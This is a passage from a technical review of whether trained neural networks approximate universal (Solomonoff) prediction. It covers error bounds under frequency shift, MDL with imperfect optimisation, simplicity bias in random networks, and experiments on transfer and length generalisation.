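Li and Teng's theorem on shifts gives a somewhat lower bound for the same case, with a simpler proof. It compares the true probabilities with the mixture's forecasts, and then the mixture's forecasts with the network's. By Solomonoff's argument, the first comparison gives a total squared difference of at most ln 2 · log2(1/w). The second gives at most η ln 2 when we average over records from the mixture. By dominance, no record is more than 1/w times as probable under the source as under the mixture,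 so the average over the source's records is at most (η/w) ln 2. The square roots of these totals add like the sides of a triangle, which gives

expected total squared error ≤ ln 2 · (√log2(1/w) + √(η/w))^2.

In the example, this is about 74,700. Guessing on a noiseless source adds 0.5 per step, so the bound allows about 149,000 steps of guessing, compared with 27 for the exact mixture. The gap would have to be below 0.00002 bits for η/w to be no larger than log2(1/w).

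#### A predictor that fails after a rare prefix

Li and Teng construct a predictor that makes errors this large. Suppose the mixture contains 2^20 equally common sources, each of which emits its own 20-symbol code and then a fixed sequence. Once the code is complete, the mixture predicts every later symbol with certainty. The altered predictor matches the mixture except after one chosen code, where it replaces the next N forecasts with 50%. Each replacement adds one bit of loss on about one record in a million, so N can be as large as 104,857 without the gap exceeding 0.1 bits. On the source with the chosen code, the altered predictor's total squared error is then at least 52,000.

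More generally, suppose a deterministic source always produces a prefix that has probability q under the mixture. The predictor can then guess for η/q steps after that prefix, rounded down. For the universal mixture, Li and Teng use sources that emit m ones, a zero, m patternless symbols and then zeros forever. Almost no other short program prints the same opening, so the opening's probability is about 2^(−K(μ)), up to a constant factor. The error on such a source can therefore be of order η · 2^(K(μ)). All the bad forecasts come during the final run of zeros, so even a very simple continuation does not ensure good predictions.

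These examples show what a gap of η permits, but not that training produces such predictors. A real network might spread its excess loss more evenly.

Putnam's argument also limits where the upper bound applies. If the gap between a computable predictor and the universal mixture stayed finite over an endless record, the predictor's total error would be finite on every computable source, including the one that emits its diagonal sequence. That is impossible, so the gap must grow without limit. For a large network, the growth this argument guarantees is negligible, because the diagonal sequence may have an extremely small weight. The gap can be finite if the record has a fixed length or the mixture itself is computable.

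### Average error and changes in frequency

The error averaged over all sources, weighted as in training, is much less sensitive to the gap. Li and Teng prove that for a gap of η bits, the network's average total squared error exceeds the exact mixture's by at most η ln 2, or about 0.07 when η is 0.1. At each point in a record, the mixture's forecast is the mean of the sources' forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities. With the same weights, the average squared distance from the sources' forecasts to the network's forecast therefore equals their average squared distance to the mixture's forecast, plus the squared distance between the network's and the mixture's forecasts. The entire excess is this last distance squared, added up over the record.

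In the example with codes, the altered predictor makes an error of about 52,000 on one source, which adds only 0.05 to the average. The failure would hardly show in a benchmark that averages over tasks in their training proportions. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can score well on average and still do badly on rare tasks. They draw a parallel with distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier work had found that distillation can improve average performance while reducing performance for underrepresented groups.

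The average result also holds for log loss but not for the Hellinger distance. Suppose a source that always emits 1 has weight 3/4 and one that always emits 0 has weight 1/4. The mixture assigns probability 75% to a first 1, but 90% would minimise the average Hellinger distance. A predictor that assigns slightly less than 75% has an excess of order √η, which is much larger than η when η is small.

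A forecaster may use the network on a different mix of sources from the one in training. Let C be the largest factor by which any source has become more frequent. The proof for a single source still works with C in place of 1/w, because no record is then more than C times as probable as before. The average excess over a mixture with the new frequencies is therefore at most

ln 2 · (√log2 C + √(Cη))^2.

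| C | Excess for the exact training mixture | Excess with a gap of 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 1,024 | 6.9 | 122 |
| 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 74,700 |

The last row includes the case where the forecaster uses the network only on the source of weight 2^(−20). With this gap, Cη exceeds log2 C once C passes about 60, and above that the network's inaccuracy contributes more to the bound than the change in frequencies does.

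If a source never occurred in training, no finite C is large enough, so the theorem gives no bound. The FourCastNet experiment is a loose parallel, since the model kept some skill on category 5 cyclones only when its training data still included strong cyclones from other ocean basins.

Switching reference machines also amounts to a change in frequencies. If each source's description lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, the switch can make a source up to 4^c times as probable. The last row of the table shows the case c = 10, where the switch adds at most 13.9 to the bound for the exact mixture, but the bound for a network with a gap of 0.1 bits is 74,700. For the 1,000-bit interpreter in the earlier example, the network's bound would exceed 10^600. A constant c that barely affects an ideal predictor over a long record can therefore make the guarantee for a trained predictor worthless.

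### Oversampling and replay

A forecaster can use the same formula to calculate how much she could gain by changing the training data. Suppose the tasks she cares about make up one millionth of the training sequences. If she raises their share to 1% and the network reaches the same gap of 0.1 bits on the new mixture, C for those tasks falls from about a million to 100, and the bound on their average excess falls from about 74,700 to 23. All other tasks become 1% less frequent, which raises the bound on their average excess only from 0.07 to 0.13.

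The bound for a group of tasks depends on their combined share of the data. A thousand rare tasks that together make up 1% of the data have the same bound of 23 on their average excess, provided the forecaster will use the network on all of them in their training proportions. The excess on any one of those tasks can still be much larger than the average.

Li and Teng apply the same reasoning to fine-tuning, in which a trained network learns from new data. Replay mixes some of the original data back in so that the network doesn't lose its earlier abilities. If half the sequences are new and half old, and the gap from this mixture is 0.1 bits, the average excess is at most about 1.5 on each group. With 90% new data, the bounds are 0.36 on the new tasks and 5.5 on the old ones. With no replay, the theorem gives no bound on the old tasks.

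If the training data include category labels, the forecaster can instead train the network to minimise the largest gap in any category. Li and Teng show that the average excess within each category is then at most ln 2 times that category's gap, however rare the category is. The network doesn't need the labels after training. This guarantee still allows large errors on a rare source within a category.

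### Limited data and longer sequences

So far, η has been the gap from the true mixture, but a network learns from a finite sample. If a possible sequence never appears in that sample, the network may give it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Li and Teng give an example with a fair coin and a learner that can choose between only two predictors, "always 0" and "1 with probability 1/4". With probability 2^(−m), all m training tosses are 0 and the learner chooses "always 0". This is very unlikely for large m, but it makes the expected divergence infinite for every finite m.

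Measuring the gap in squared error avoids the problem, because squared error cannot become infinite on a record of fixed length. The expected gap is then at most the sum of the errors from the network's limited flexibility and imperfect training, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. But in the proof, this term shrinks at a rate that depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all strings of 20 binary symbols can occur, that probability is at most one in a million, so the guarantee requires well over a trillion training sequences, and it has no practical value for longer sequences.

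The analysis also assumes that training and test sequences have the same length, and Li and Teng leave open the extension to longer sequences. A gap measured over 1,000 symbols does not constrain the network's forecasts after symbol 1,000, because a predictor could match the mixture exactly up to that point and guess from then on. If a forecaster trains a model on one-year records and runs it for ten years, these theorems give no guarantee for the last nine years.

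Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them. The paper is a recent preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

### Choosing a single model

For longer sequences, Li and Teng suggest that a network keep learning as data arrive, guided by minimum description length (MDL). An MDL predictor chooses one model at each step instead of averaging over many. It picks the model ν that minimises

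λ · log2(1/w_ν) + log2(1/ν(x)),

where w_ν is the model's prior weight and x is the record so far. With w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), the first term is λ times the model's description length, and the second is its log loss on the record. The number λ sets how heavily complexity counts.

Finding the exact minimum is usually impractical. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, ask what happens if the chosen model's score may exceed the minimum by up to s bits. If the true source has weight w and λ is at least 1, they prove that

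expected total squared error ≤ 336 · λ · 2^(s/λ) / w.

The total is finite, but for a source of weight 2^(−20), with λ = 1 and no slack, the bound is about 350 million, compared with 14 for the exact mixture. Li and colleagues also show that the growth with 1/w is unavoidable in the worst case. Up to about 1/w rival models can have a weight of at least w. A predictor that follows one model at a time may try many of them in turn, making errors with each, whereas a mixture discounts all the failing rivals at once.

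With λ = 1, a slack of 10 bits multiplies the bound by 1,024. With λ = 10, the combined factor λ · 2^(s/λ) is 20, so a stronger penalty on complexity makes the method less sensitive to poor optimisation.

If λ is below 1, a fixed slack can lead to endless errors. Suppose a fair coin has produced 1,000 tosses and λ is 0.9. The fair-coin model has a log loss of 1,000 bits. A model that stores the tosses and then prints zeros has a description of a little over 1,000 bits and no log loss, so its score is only a little over 900. The predictor can choose such a model after every toss, and it would then predict each next toss with certainty, with a squared error of 0.5 per step.

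A percentage tolerance fails for every λ. Suppose the score may exceed the minimum by 1%. After a million fair tosses, the minimum is about a million bits, so the slack is about 10,000 bits. A model that gives heads 55% loses about 7,250 bits more than the fair-coin model, so the predictor may choose it. The slack and the extra loss both grow in proportion to the number of tosses, so the wrong model typically remains acceptable however many tosses follow. Its squared error is 0.005 per toss, or 5,000 over the next million tosses.

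Developers usually report a network's loss per symbol. If that loss stays even 0.1% above the minimum, the total excess grows with the length of the record and eventually exceeds any fixed slack or gap.

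## Checking whether neural networks favour short rules

An MDL predictor penalises long model descriptions, but ordinary training only minimises the loss on the data. If a network still favours short rules, the preference must come from its architecture, its starting weights or the training method.

Suppose we draw a network's weights at random, and let Q(f) be the probability that the network computes the rule f. If f is the true rule and the labels have no noise, a forecaster who starts with Q as her prior and updates it after every label will have a total log loss of at most log2(1/Q(f)) bits. For a predictor that weights rules by program length, the limit is about K(f) bits. Q therefore gives a similar guarantee as long as Q(f) is never far below 2^(−K(f)), which is the only property of the preference that matters here. A general tendency to avoid complicated rules is not enough, because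 random networks might still almost never compute some rule with a 50-bit program, and the limit for that rule could then be thousands of bits.

### Rules that random networks compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, estimated these probabilities for a very small problem. Their networks take seven yes/no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 answers specifies a rule, and there are 2^128 rules, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers and a width of 40, and recorded the rule each draw produced. They scored each rule's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low when the string of answers consists largely of repeated pieces.

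When the network's weights were drawn from a bell curve with a spread of 1, the probability of a rule fell roughly like 2^(−K), where K is its measured complexity. The rate matters because the number of rules with complexity K grows like 2^K. If a rule's probability falls like 2^(−αK), the total probability of all rules with complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). With α = 1, this total is the same at every complexity, and Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution of this kind. With α = 0.9, any one rule of complexity 20 is 2^90 times as probable as any one rule of complexity 120, yet the rules of complexity 120 have 1,024 times the total probability of those of complexity 20.

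A spread of 8 weakened the bias in this way. The simplest rules were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but most random networks computed complex ones. Mingard and colleagues therefore compared two networks with the same architecture but different strengths of bias. They trained each network until it fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested it on the other 64. The training half fits 2^64 rules, and choosing one of them at random does no better than chance on the test half. The network with the weaker bias made many more errors when the true rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. In a related test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the network with the stronger bias found no rule with a complexity much above 70, and the one with the weaker bias found none much below 70.

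The spread of the starting weights could also affect how training proceeds, so this comparison alone does not show that the prior causes the difference. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the result of training without training any networks. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. A rule that is wrong on 10% of inputs, for example, has about a one in 850 chance of fitting 64 examples. They multiplied the probability of fitting the examples by the share of random networks at each complexity. The result closely matched the distribution of rules found by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time.

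The same pattern appeared in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and in networks trained on 5,000 small photographs. A larger spread made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. The measure of complexity was how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the data. These problems were too large for the full calculation.

These results support a preference for simple rules, but they do not yet establish the lower limit on Q(f) that the guarantees need. A sample of 100 million networks cannot measure probabilities far below one in 100 million, or about 2^(−27). If a rule with a 50-bit program never appears in the sample, its probability might be 2^(−50) or 2^(−500). The general formula that Mingard and colleagues cite limits how probable complex rules can be, but does not ensure that every simple rule is common.

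The Lempel–Ziv measure also differs from program length because, like Goldblum and colleagues' repetition score, it misses patterns such as the digits of π. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures. But on strings this short, changing the reference machine can change K by more than the string's whole length, so none of these measurements can single out the universal prior.

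### Why unused weights favor small networks

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower limit on Q(f) for rules that a narrow network can compute. It analyses guess and check, which draws random weights until the network fits every training example. In earlier small-scale experiments, Chiang and colleagues found that networks produced this way predict new data as well as networks trained in the usual way.

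Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, and each weight takes one of 256 values with equal probability. Suppose also that a network with only ten hidden units computes the true rule. The wide network can copy the narrow one by giving ten of its units the same weights and setting the outgoing weights of the other 990 to zero. The incoming weights of those 990 units can then take any values. Only 2,011 of the wide network's 102,001 weights have to be right, so

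Q(f) ≥ 256^(−2,011) = 2^(−16,088).

Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guess and check has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the number of training examples exceeds

(ln(1/Q(f)) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For an error rate of 10% and δ = 1%, about 112,000 examples are enough. A standard count based on all 102,001 weights gives 5.7 million. Both figures depend on the training and test examples being independent draws from the same distribution, so they do not apply if the distribution changes between training and testing.

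The narrow network's size is still a poor substitute for program length. Silencing the 990 unused units takes 7,920 of the 16,088 bits. With 10,000 hidden units instead of 1,000, the total would rise by another 72,000 bits, although the rule would be the same. A universal machine does not read past the end of a program, so unused space adds nothing to the program's length.

The count also doesn't reflect patterns among the weights. If a rule applies the same small test at 50 positions in the input, a program can store the test once and loop over the positions. An ordinary fully connected network has to store it 50 times. Convolutional networks reuse weights across positions, so they would need fewer weights for this rule, but they might not for a rule with a different kind of repetition.

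### From random programs to random weights

In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq tries to connect random weights directly to algorithmic probability. He starts from singular learning theory (SLT), which relates a network's prediction error to the volume of weight settings that fit the data. SLT assumes independent draws from one distribution. He aims to replace that assumption with the approach of algorithmic information theory (AIT), whose bounds allow the inputs to change.

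He begins by giving equal weight to all programs that are exactly T bits long. If a rule needs only C bits, the remaining T − C bits can be anything, so at least 2^(T−C) of the 2^T programs compute the rule, a share of at least 2^(−C). With T = 1,000, for example, at least 2^800 programs compute a 200-bit rule, a share of at least 2^(−200). Equal weights on long programs thus favor short rules without an explicit penalty on length.

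The next step is to limit the programs' running time and memory. If the true source needs more than the limits allow, any program that stays within them can stand in for it, as in the bound for sources with no program.

Bushnaq then replaces programs with weight settings. The prior is uniform over a cube, so each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in a fixed interval. Choose a reference setting w* and a tolerance ε. Consider all the settings whose log probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε bits on every possible input. If these settings fill a fraction 2^(−C) of the cube, then over N labels

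expected total log loss ≤ C + Nε + expected total log loss of w*.

To prove this, Bushnaq keeps only the part of the mixture that comes from those settings. They have a total weight of 2^(−C), and each gives the N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them. Taking logarithms turns these two factors into the extra terms C and Nε. If C is 5,000 bits and ε is 0.001, the Bayesian network's total log loss over a million labels is at most 6,000 bits higher than that of w*, an average of 0.006 bits per label.

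The inputs can come from any distribution and change at any time. To allow this, C has to count agreement on every possible input. In the rain example, SLT would measure agreement only on coastal days, where the wind rule and the humidity rule never differ. Bushnaq's count distinguishes the two rules because it includes humid days with a land wind, when they disagree. This makes the volume around either rule smaller and C larger. He does not know how much larger C is for real networks, or whether existing sampling methods could estimate it.

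As with the earlier bounds, the learner must keep updating after the shift, and all 6,000 bits of extra loss could occur after it. Bushnaq's learner also averages over all weight settings, while ordinary training produces one. Mingard and colleagues cite a comparison across many datasets and architectures in which both favored roughly the same functions, but this is an empirical finding that Bushnaq's proof does not cover.

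#### The missing step to universal machines

Even for the Bayesian learner, the bound compares a network only with other settings of the same network. Bushnaq states two conjectures to connect the bound to short programs. The first is that a predictor based on programs does nearly as well as one based on networks, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. He expects something like this to be true because a computer can simulate any network.

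A forecaster needs the converse, that the network does nearly as well as the best short program, apart from the overhead of simulating the reference machine. Bushnaq thinks this is false for architectures in general. His proof applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials resemble random programs.

Bushnaq had hoped for a stronger result. In *Proof idea*, a sketch from February 2025, he thought it might be possible to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks amounts to a time-limited form of Solomonoff induction. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, can simulate a computer with limited time and memory when they write out intermediate steps, but he could not complete the proof even for them.

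He explains the difficulty in the comments on *From SLT to AIT*. Suppose each hidden unit stores one bit of a program. A short program leaves many units unused, and a strongly negative bias can stop those units from firing. Their other weights can then take almost any value, but large enough values would switch the units back on. The resulting bound contains a multiple of the program's length, instead of the length plus a constant. If the multiple were 1.5, a 200-bit rule would count as 300 bits, and its guaranteed weight would fall by a factor of 2^100.

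Commenters mostly looked for ways around this problem. One asked whether recurrent networks would work, and another whether the program could fill every weight. A participant in the discussion of *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* was more critical of the general idea, arguing that the analogy with random programs is far from enough reason to expect Bayesian networks to generalise well. The participant also argued that different architectures, priors and tasks probably produce learners that behave very differently.

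### How the units of measurement can change the bias

The rain rules show how much can depend on the architecture and the way it receives its data. Take a single unit that forecasts rain when

a · wind + b · humidity > 0.

Sea wind and humid air are each coded as 1, and land wind and dry air as −1. If a and b are independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero, the unit fits all the coastal days whenever a + b is positive. On humid days with a land wind, it forecasts rain if b is greater than a, which by symmetry is true of half the units that fit the coastal days.

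If the forecaster records humidity as 10 and −10, the share of fitting units that forecast rain on those days rises to 94%. If she rescales the wind instead, the share falls to 6%. The humidity rule only has to check whether a number is positive, so rescaling does not change the length of its program. For this unit, however, rescaling shifts the odds between the two rules from 1:1 to about 15:1.

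Developers often rescale inputs to a common range, which would make the odds even again here. But rescaling is also a choice about which rules should be easy for the network to learn, and developers cannot tell from the coastal record whether it is the right choice.

### Small circuits and short programs

In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) compares networks with circuits instead of programs. A circuit's size is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates it contains. For a function of real numbers, the smallest adequate circuit depends on the permitted error ε, and Jacot considers functions for which that circuit's size grows no faster than ε^(−γ) as ε shrinks. From published error rates, he estimates γ is about 18 for large language models. At that rate, halving the error could require 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many gates.

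No known method finds the smallest circuit much faster than brute force. Jacot proves that when γ is greater than 2, the functions with small circuits form a set that is convex up to a constant factor, so an average of such functions also has a fairly small circuit. Optimisation is often much easier on convex sets, and networks, unlike circuits, can change gradually.

He then links circuit size to a measure R of the weights in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. R is roughly the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly the network's output depends on that weight. If R is small, one can remove all but about R²/ε² connections without changing the output by more than ε. Conversely, a function with small circuits has a network with a fairly small R.

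The two directions do not match exactly, because converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If 1,000 gates are enough for a function, minimising R guarantees only a circuit of up to about a million gates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. R also penalises sudden jumps. The rule "count the day as rainy above 5 mm" is one comparison in a program, but a continuous network can only approximate it, and closer approximations need steeper slopes. Jacot has not proved that training minimises R. He leaves finding a suitable measure that gradient descent provably minimises to future work.

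A small circuit always has a fairly short description, because listing 1,000 gates takes around 22 bits per gate, or 22,000 bits in total. But even the smallest circuit for a rule can be much larger than the shortest program, because a program can repeat a step thousands of times, while a circuit needs new gates for every repetition. Jacot therefore expects circuit size to work worst where a rule's running time is much greater than its description length.

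One example is Rule 30, the cellular automaton on which Finzi and colleagues' networks made no progress. Updating one cell takes about five gates, so the obvious circuit for 48 updates of 64 cells has about 15,000 gates, and the one for 4,800 updates has about 1.5 million. The program only needs a larger update count, which takes a few more bits. A speed prior would add less than 7 bits to the penalty for taking 100 times as many steps. A network that favoured small circuits would therefore penalise long computations far more heavily than even a speed prior does.

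### What training actually finds

Developers could also add the missing penalty on description length to the training objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, study this option for transformers. For weights h with prior probability α(h), the objective is

log2(1/α(h)) + log2(1/p(labels | inputs, h)).

The first term is the description length of the weights, and the second is the log loss. The choice of α is crucial because a prior that assigns the same number of bits to every weight would make any large network look complex, even if the function it computes is simple.

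Shaw and colleagues prove that better priors exist. As the network's layers and context window grow, the minimum of the objective comes within a constant of the best total that any computable description of this kind could achieve. In their construction, a transformer simulates a universal computer and reads its program from extra learned inputs placed before the data. The prior gives a program of z bits a weight of 2^(−z). They avoid the obstacle in Bushnaq's argument by choosing the prior over network weights instead of taking a uniform one.

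They point out that the guarantee holds only in the limit and up to a constant, and that it concerns the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. On an algorithmic task, they tested a version of the objective that gradient-based methods can optimise. The objective favoured a hand-built solution that had a short description and generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find such a solution. The network could represent the short rule and the objective rewarded it, so the failure came from the search.

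The bias at random initialisation may explain little about language models. In Goldblum and colleagues' test, untrained versions of GPT-2 barely preferred repetitive sequences, while trained versions preferred them strongly. Mingard and colleagues suggest much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial simplicity bias. Ebtekar and colleagues think universal induction is a reasonable idealised description of modern AI systems, but they call the evidence preliminary. A trained language model may strongly favour a rule with a long program if that rule is common in human writing.

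A forecaster therefore cannot use a rule's program length to estimate its weight in her network. She can test the network's preference more directly by training it from many random starts and comparing the forecasts on inputs where the rival rules disagree. In the rain example, she would enter humid days with a land wind and count how many of the trained networks forecast rain. This requires no labels, but it shows only which rule the network favours. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that on hard problems, a simple rule that fits the training data often relies on a superficial feature and fails elsewhere.

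## Testing a trained predictor under shift

Developers can try to give a network the universal predictor's preference for short programs by training it on the output of random programs. Two groups have trained networks this way and then tested them on data from other sources.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs for up to 1,000 steps each on a universal machine with seven instructions. They trained networks of five designs to predict the programs' outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. They then fixed the weights and tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and on Markov sources, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols.

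Grau-Moya and colleagues report that the transformers achieved "a small increase in accuracy" on the algorithmic tasks. LSTMs, an older design that reads symbols one at a time and keeps a running memory, transferred best to the Markov sources. Both tests compared the networks with a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. That predictor is easy to beat, because a network only has to notice which symbols have been common so far.

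Most programs drawn uniformly at random print nothing interesting. Drawing them from a simple statistical model instead gave 137 times as many useful ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the prior stays universal under mild conditions on how one draws the programs. The new prior is the algorithmic probability of some other reference machine, so choosing how to draw the programs also chooses a description language, with the same risk that the constants become large.

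In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), one network, the generator, writes programs, and another, the learner, is trained to predict their output. Both start from random weights. The generator earns a reward when a program's output would move the learner's weights along the same line as their movement over the second half of training so far. Output that the learner already predicts well would hardly change the weights, and random noise would change them in unrelated directions, so the generator earns little for either.

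They tested the learner on bytes from ordinary files, without training it on any of them. A byte has 256 possible values, so guessing evenly costs 8 bits per byte. These are the results for networks with a million parameters:

| Test data | Trained on fixed random programs | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
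| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Training on fixed random programs barely helped with text, code or photographs, partly because such programs rarely produce even familiar mathematical patterns. Among 164 million of them, Cowsik and colleagues found 1,526 that printed arithmetic sequences, but none that printed Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. The generator had produced all of these by round 512, after writing about half a million new programs.

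The lower figures still need careful reading. The DNA file uses eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case. Guessing evenly among them takes 3 bits per symbol, so the network trained on fixed programs seems to have learned little more than which symbols occur. Lower case marks repetitive regions and comes in runs, so case is fairly easy to predict. A predictor that always got the case right and guessed the base would need 2 bits per symbol, so a score of 2.29 need not reflect any pattern in the bases themselves. For English text, self-play at this size scored 5.34 bits per character, which is worse than the 4.5 to 5 bits or so needed by a code based only on how often each character occurs.

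Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on sequences from random grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. These networks beat self-play on text and code but did much worse on images, music, audio and speech. Their narrower bias improved predictions on data it suited and worsened them elsewhere.

With larger networks and more training, the self-play loss fell roughly as E + A · C^(−b), where C is computation and E, A and b are fitted constants. For text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removed about a quarter of the loss above the floor E. Cowsik and colleagues attribute part of this floor to facts about the world, which self-play cannot supply. For example, searching through programs cannot reveal which words English speakers use for rain.

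Self-play did make later training on real data faster. A network that started from the self-play weights needed 320 million tokens of audio to converge, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. By the end, the difference in loss between them had narrowed considerably. These token counts don't include the self-play training itself.

The experiments cover only networks with fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also used the loss on real text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so real data had some influence even though the networks never trained on it.

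### Transfer in larger and smaller models

In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review experiments by their own research group, including one on much larger models. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size and audio to 21.0%. Among specialised formats, PNG compressed the images to 61.7% and FLAC compressed the audio to 30.3%. These percentages exclude the size of the model, which is 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, compared with 1 GB of test data.

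Smaller models have not matched this transfer. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 GB of text, images or audio, or mixtures of these. The models compressed new files well if training had included that type of data, but transfer to other types was "generally weak". For instance, a model trained on text and images also worked on images from other collections but not on audio. Genewein and colleagues note that broad transfer must begin somewhere between 20 million and several billion parameters, and that the mix of training data may also matter.

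Good compression does not show that a network weights explanations by the length of their programs. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any sufficiently general predictor will exploit visible regularities, so success in exploiting them cannot distinguish Solomonoff induction from other methods.

### Inputs that training did not cover

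The training loss depends only on the forecasts a network makes after records in its training data. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that after other records, the network's forecasts may differ from the exact Bayesian predictor's by any amount.

Training on random programs does not avoid this problem. They can in principle print any finite string, but the training set includes only some of them. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network for 500,000 steps on 128 sequences at a time, or 64 million sequences in total. If all seven instructions were equally likely, a particular ten-instruction program would come up about once in 282 million draws. It would probably never appear in training, although another program might print the same output. Each program also ran for at most 1,000 steps, which excludes every pattern that takes longer to compute.

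Nobody knows exactly which tasks the training data of large language models include. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the models may succeed on apparently new tasks because the data are so broad that the tasks are not really new, or because the architecture has a bias that happens to suit them. Researchers have not determined which explanation is correct. Under the first, past success gives a forecaster little reason to trust the model on something absent from its training data.

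One check on whether a model updates like a Bayesian needs no knowledge of its training data. Suppose a coin has come up heads three times in four tosses. Laplace's rule now gives heads a probability of 2/3. After another head it would give 5/7, and after a tail 4/7. Weighting these by the chances of a head and a tail gives

(2/3) · (5/7) + (1/3) · (4/7) = 2/3,

which is the current forecast. Every Bayesian forecast has this property when the order of the observations does not matter, since otherwise the forecaster could predict which way her own forecast was about to move. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues tested language models for this property and found systematic violations. A model that fails this test has no claim to the Bayesian error bounds, even if its forecasts are accurate on average.

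### Changes at a different rate from training

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), Genewein and several of the same colleagues trained networks on tosses of a coin whose bias changed at unannounced times. According to the 2026 review, LSTMs and transformers came close to the exact Bayesian predictor, which was partition tree weighting for one of the sources. Although their weights were fixed after training, the networks quickly dropped their old estimate of the bias when it changed.

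The networks had also learned when changes tended to occur in their training data. Networks trained on the partition tree source did worse than the best predictor for a different distribution of change times when tested on that distribution. The exact algorithm has the same weakness. In a 256-step sequence from the partition tree source, the chance of a cut after step 128 is one half, because that is the first place the tree can divide the sequence. A cut after step 127 requires eight successive divisions, so its chance is 1 in 256. A network that has learned these odds will respond more slowly to a change after step 127 than to one after step 128.

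We can calculate how much a wrong rate of change costs. Suppose the chance of a change at each step is 1% in training and 10% in use, and each new bias comes from the same distribution as before. Then even a perfectly trained network may lose up to

0.1 · log2(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 · log2(0.9/0.99) = 0.21 bits

more per step than one trained at the right rate, or 53 bits over 256 steps. The formula is the KL divergence per step between the two sources for an observer who also sees the date of every change. Hiding the dates can only make the sources harder to tell apart, so the network's extra loss cannot be larger. If the rate is 10% in training and 1% in use, the limit is 0.10 bits per step, or 26 bits over 256 steps.

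Both limits grow with the length of the record, because the network was never trained to infer the rate of change from the data. A developer can avoid this growth by varying the rate across training sequences. If ten rates are equally common in training and the right one is among them, the ideal network loses at most log2 10, or 3.3, extra bits in total. A forecaster who doesn't know how often conditions will change should prefer a model trained on many rates to one trained only on her best guess.

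### Sequences longer than those in training

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained another set of networks directly on Markov sources, for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists. On sequences of 256 steps, the training length, both the largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched this predictor. They then ran the same networks on sequences of 1,024 steps from the same kind of source. The exact predictor still worked perfectly, the LSTMs got somewhat worse, and the transformers failed badly.

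Neither the source nor the frequency of any symbol had changed. The likely cause is that transformers receive a code for each symbol's position, and training had not included the codes for positions above 256. An LSTM has no position codes because it processes the symbols in order.

On the algorithmic tasks, results at the training length of 256 steps were even more misleading. Of the networks trained directly on those tasks, the largest transformer was clearly the best at that length, but transformers again failed to generalise to 1,024 steps. A developer who compared the designs only at the training length would have chosen a network that fails on longer records.

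The result shows that a network can match the ideal predictor throughout its training range, with no sign that it will fail beyond that range. These networks are small and date from 2024, so the result may not hold for every current transformer. The equivalent test for a weather model is to train it on one-year records and run it for four years.

### When the simpler feature is the wrong one

A network can also fail on inputs of normal length because it relies on the wrong feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' accuracy to about chance, while shuffling the photographs had almost no effect. The networks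 had relied almost entirely on the digits, which are easier to tell apart.

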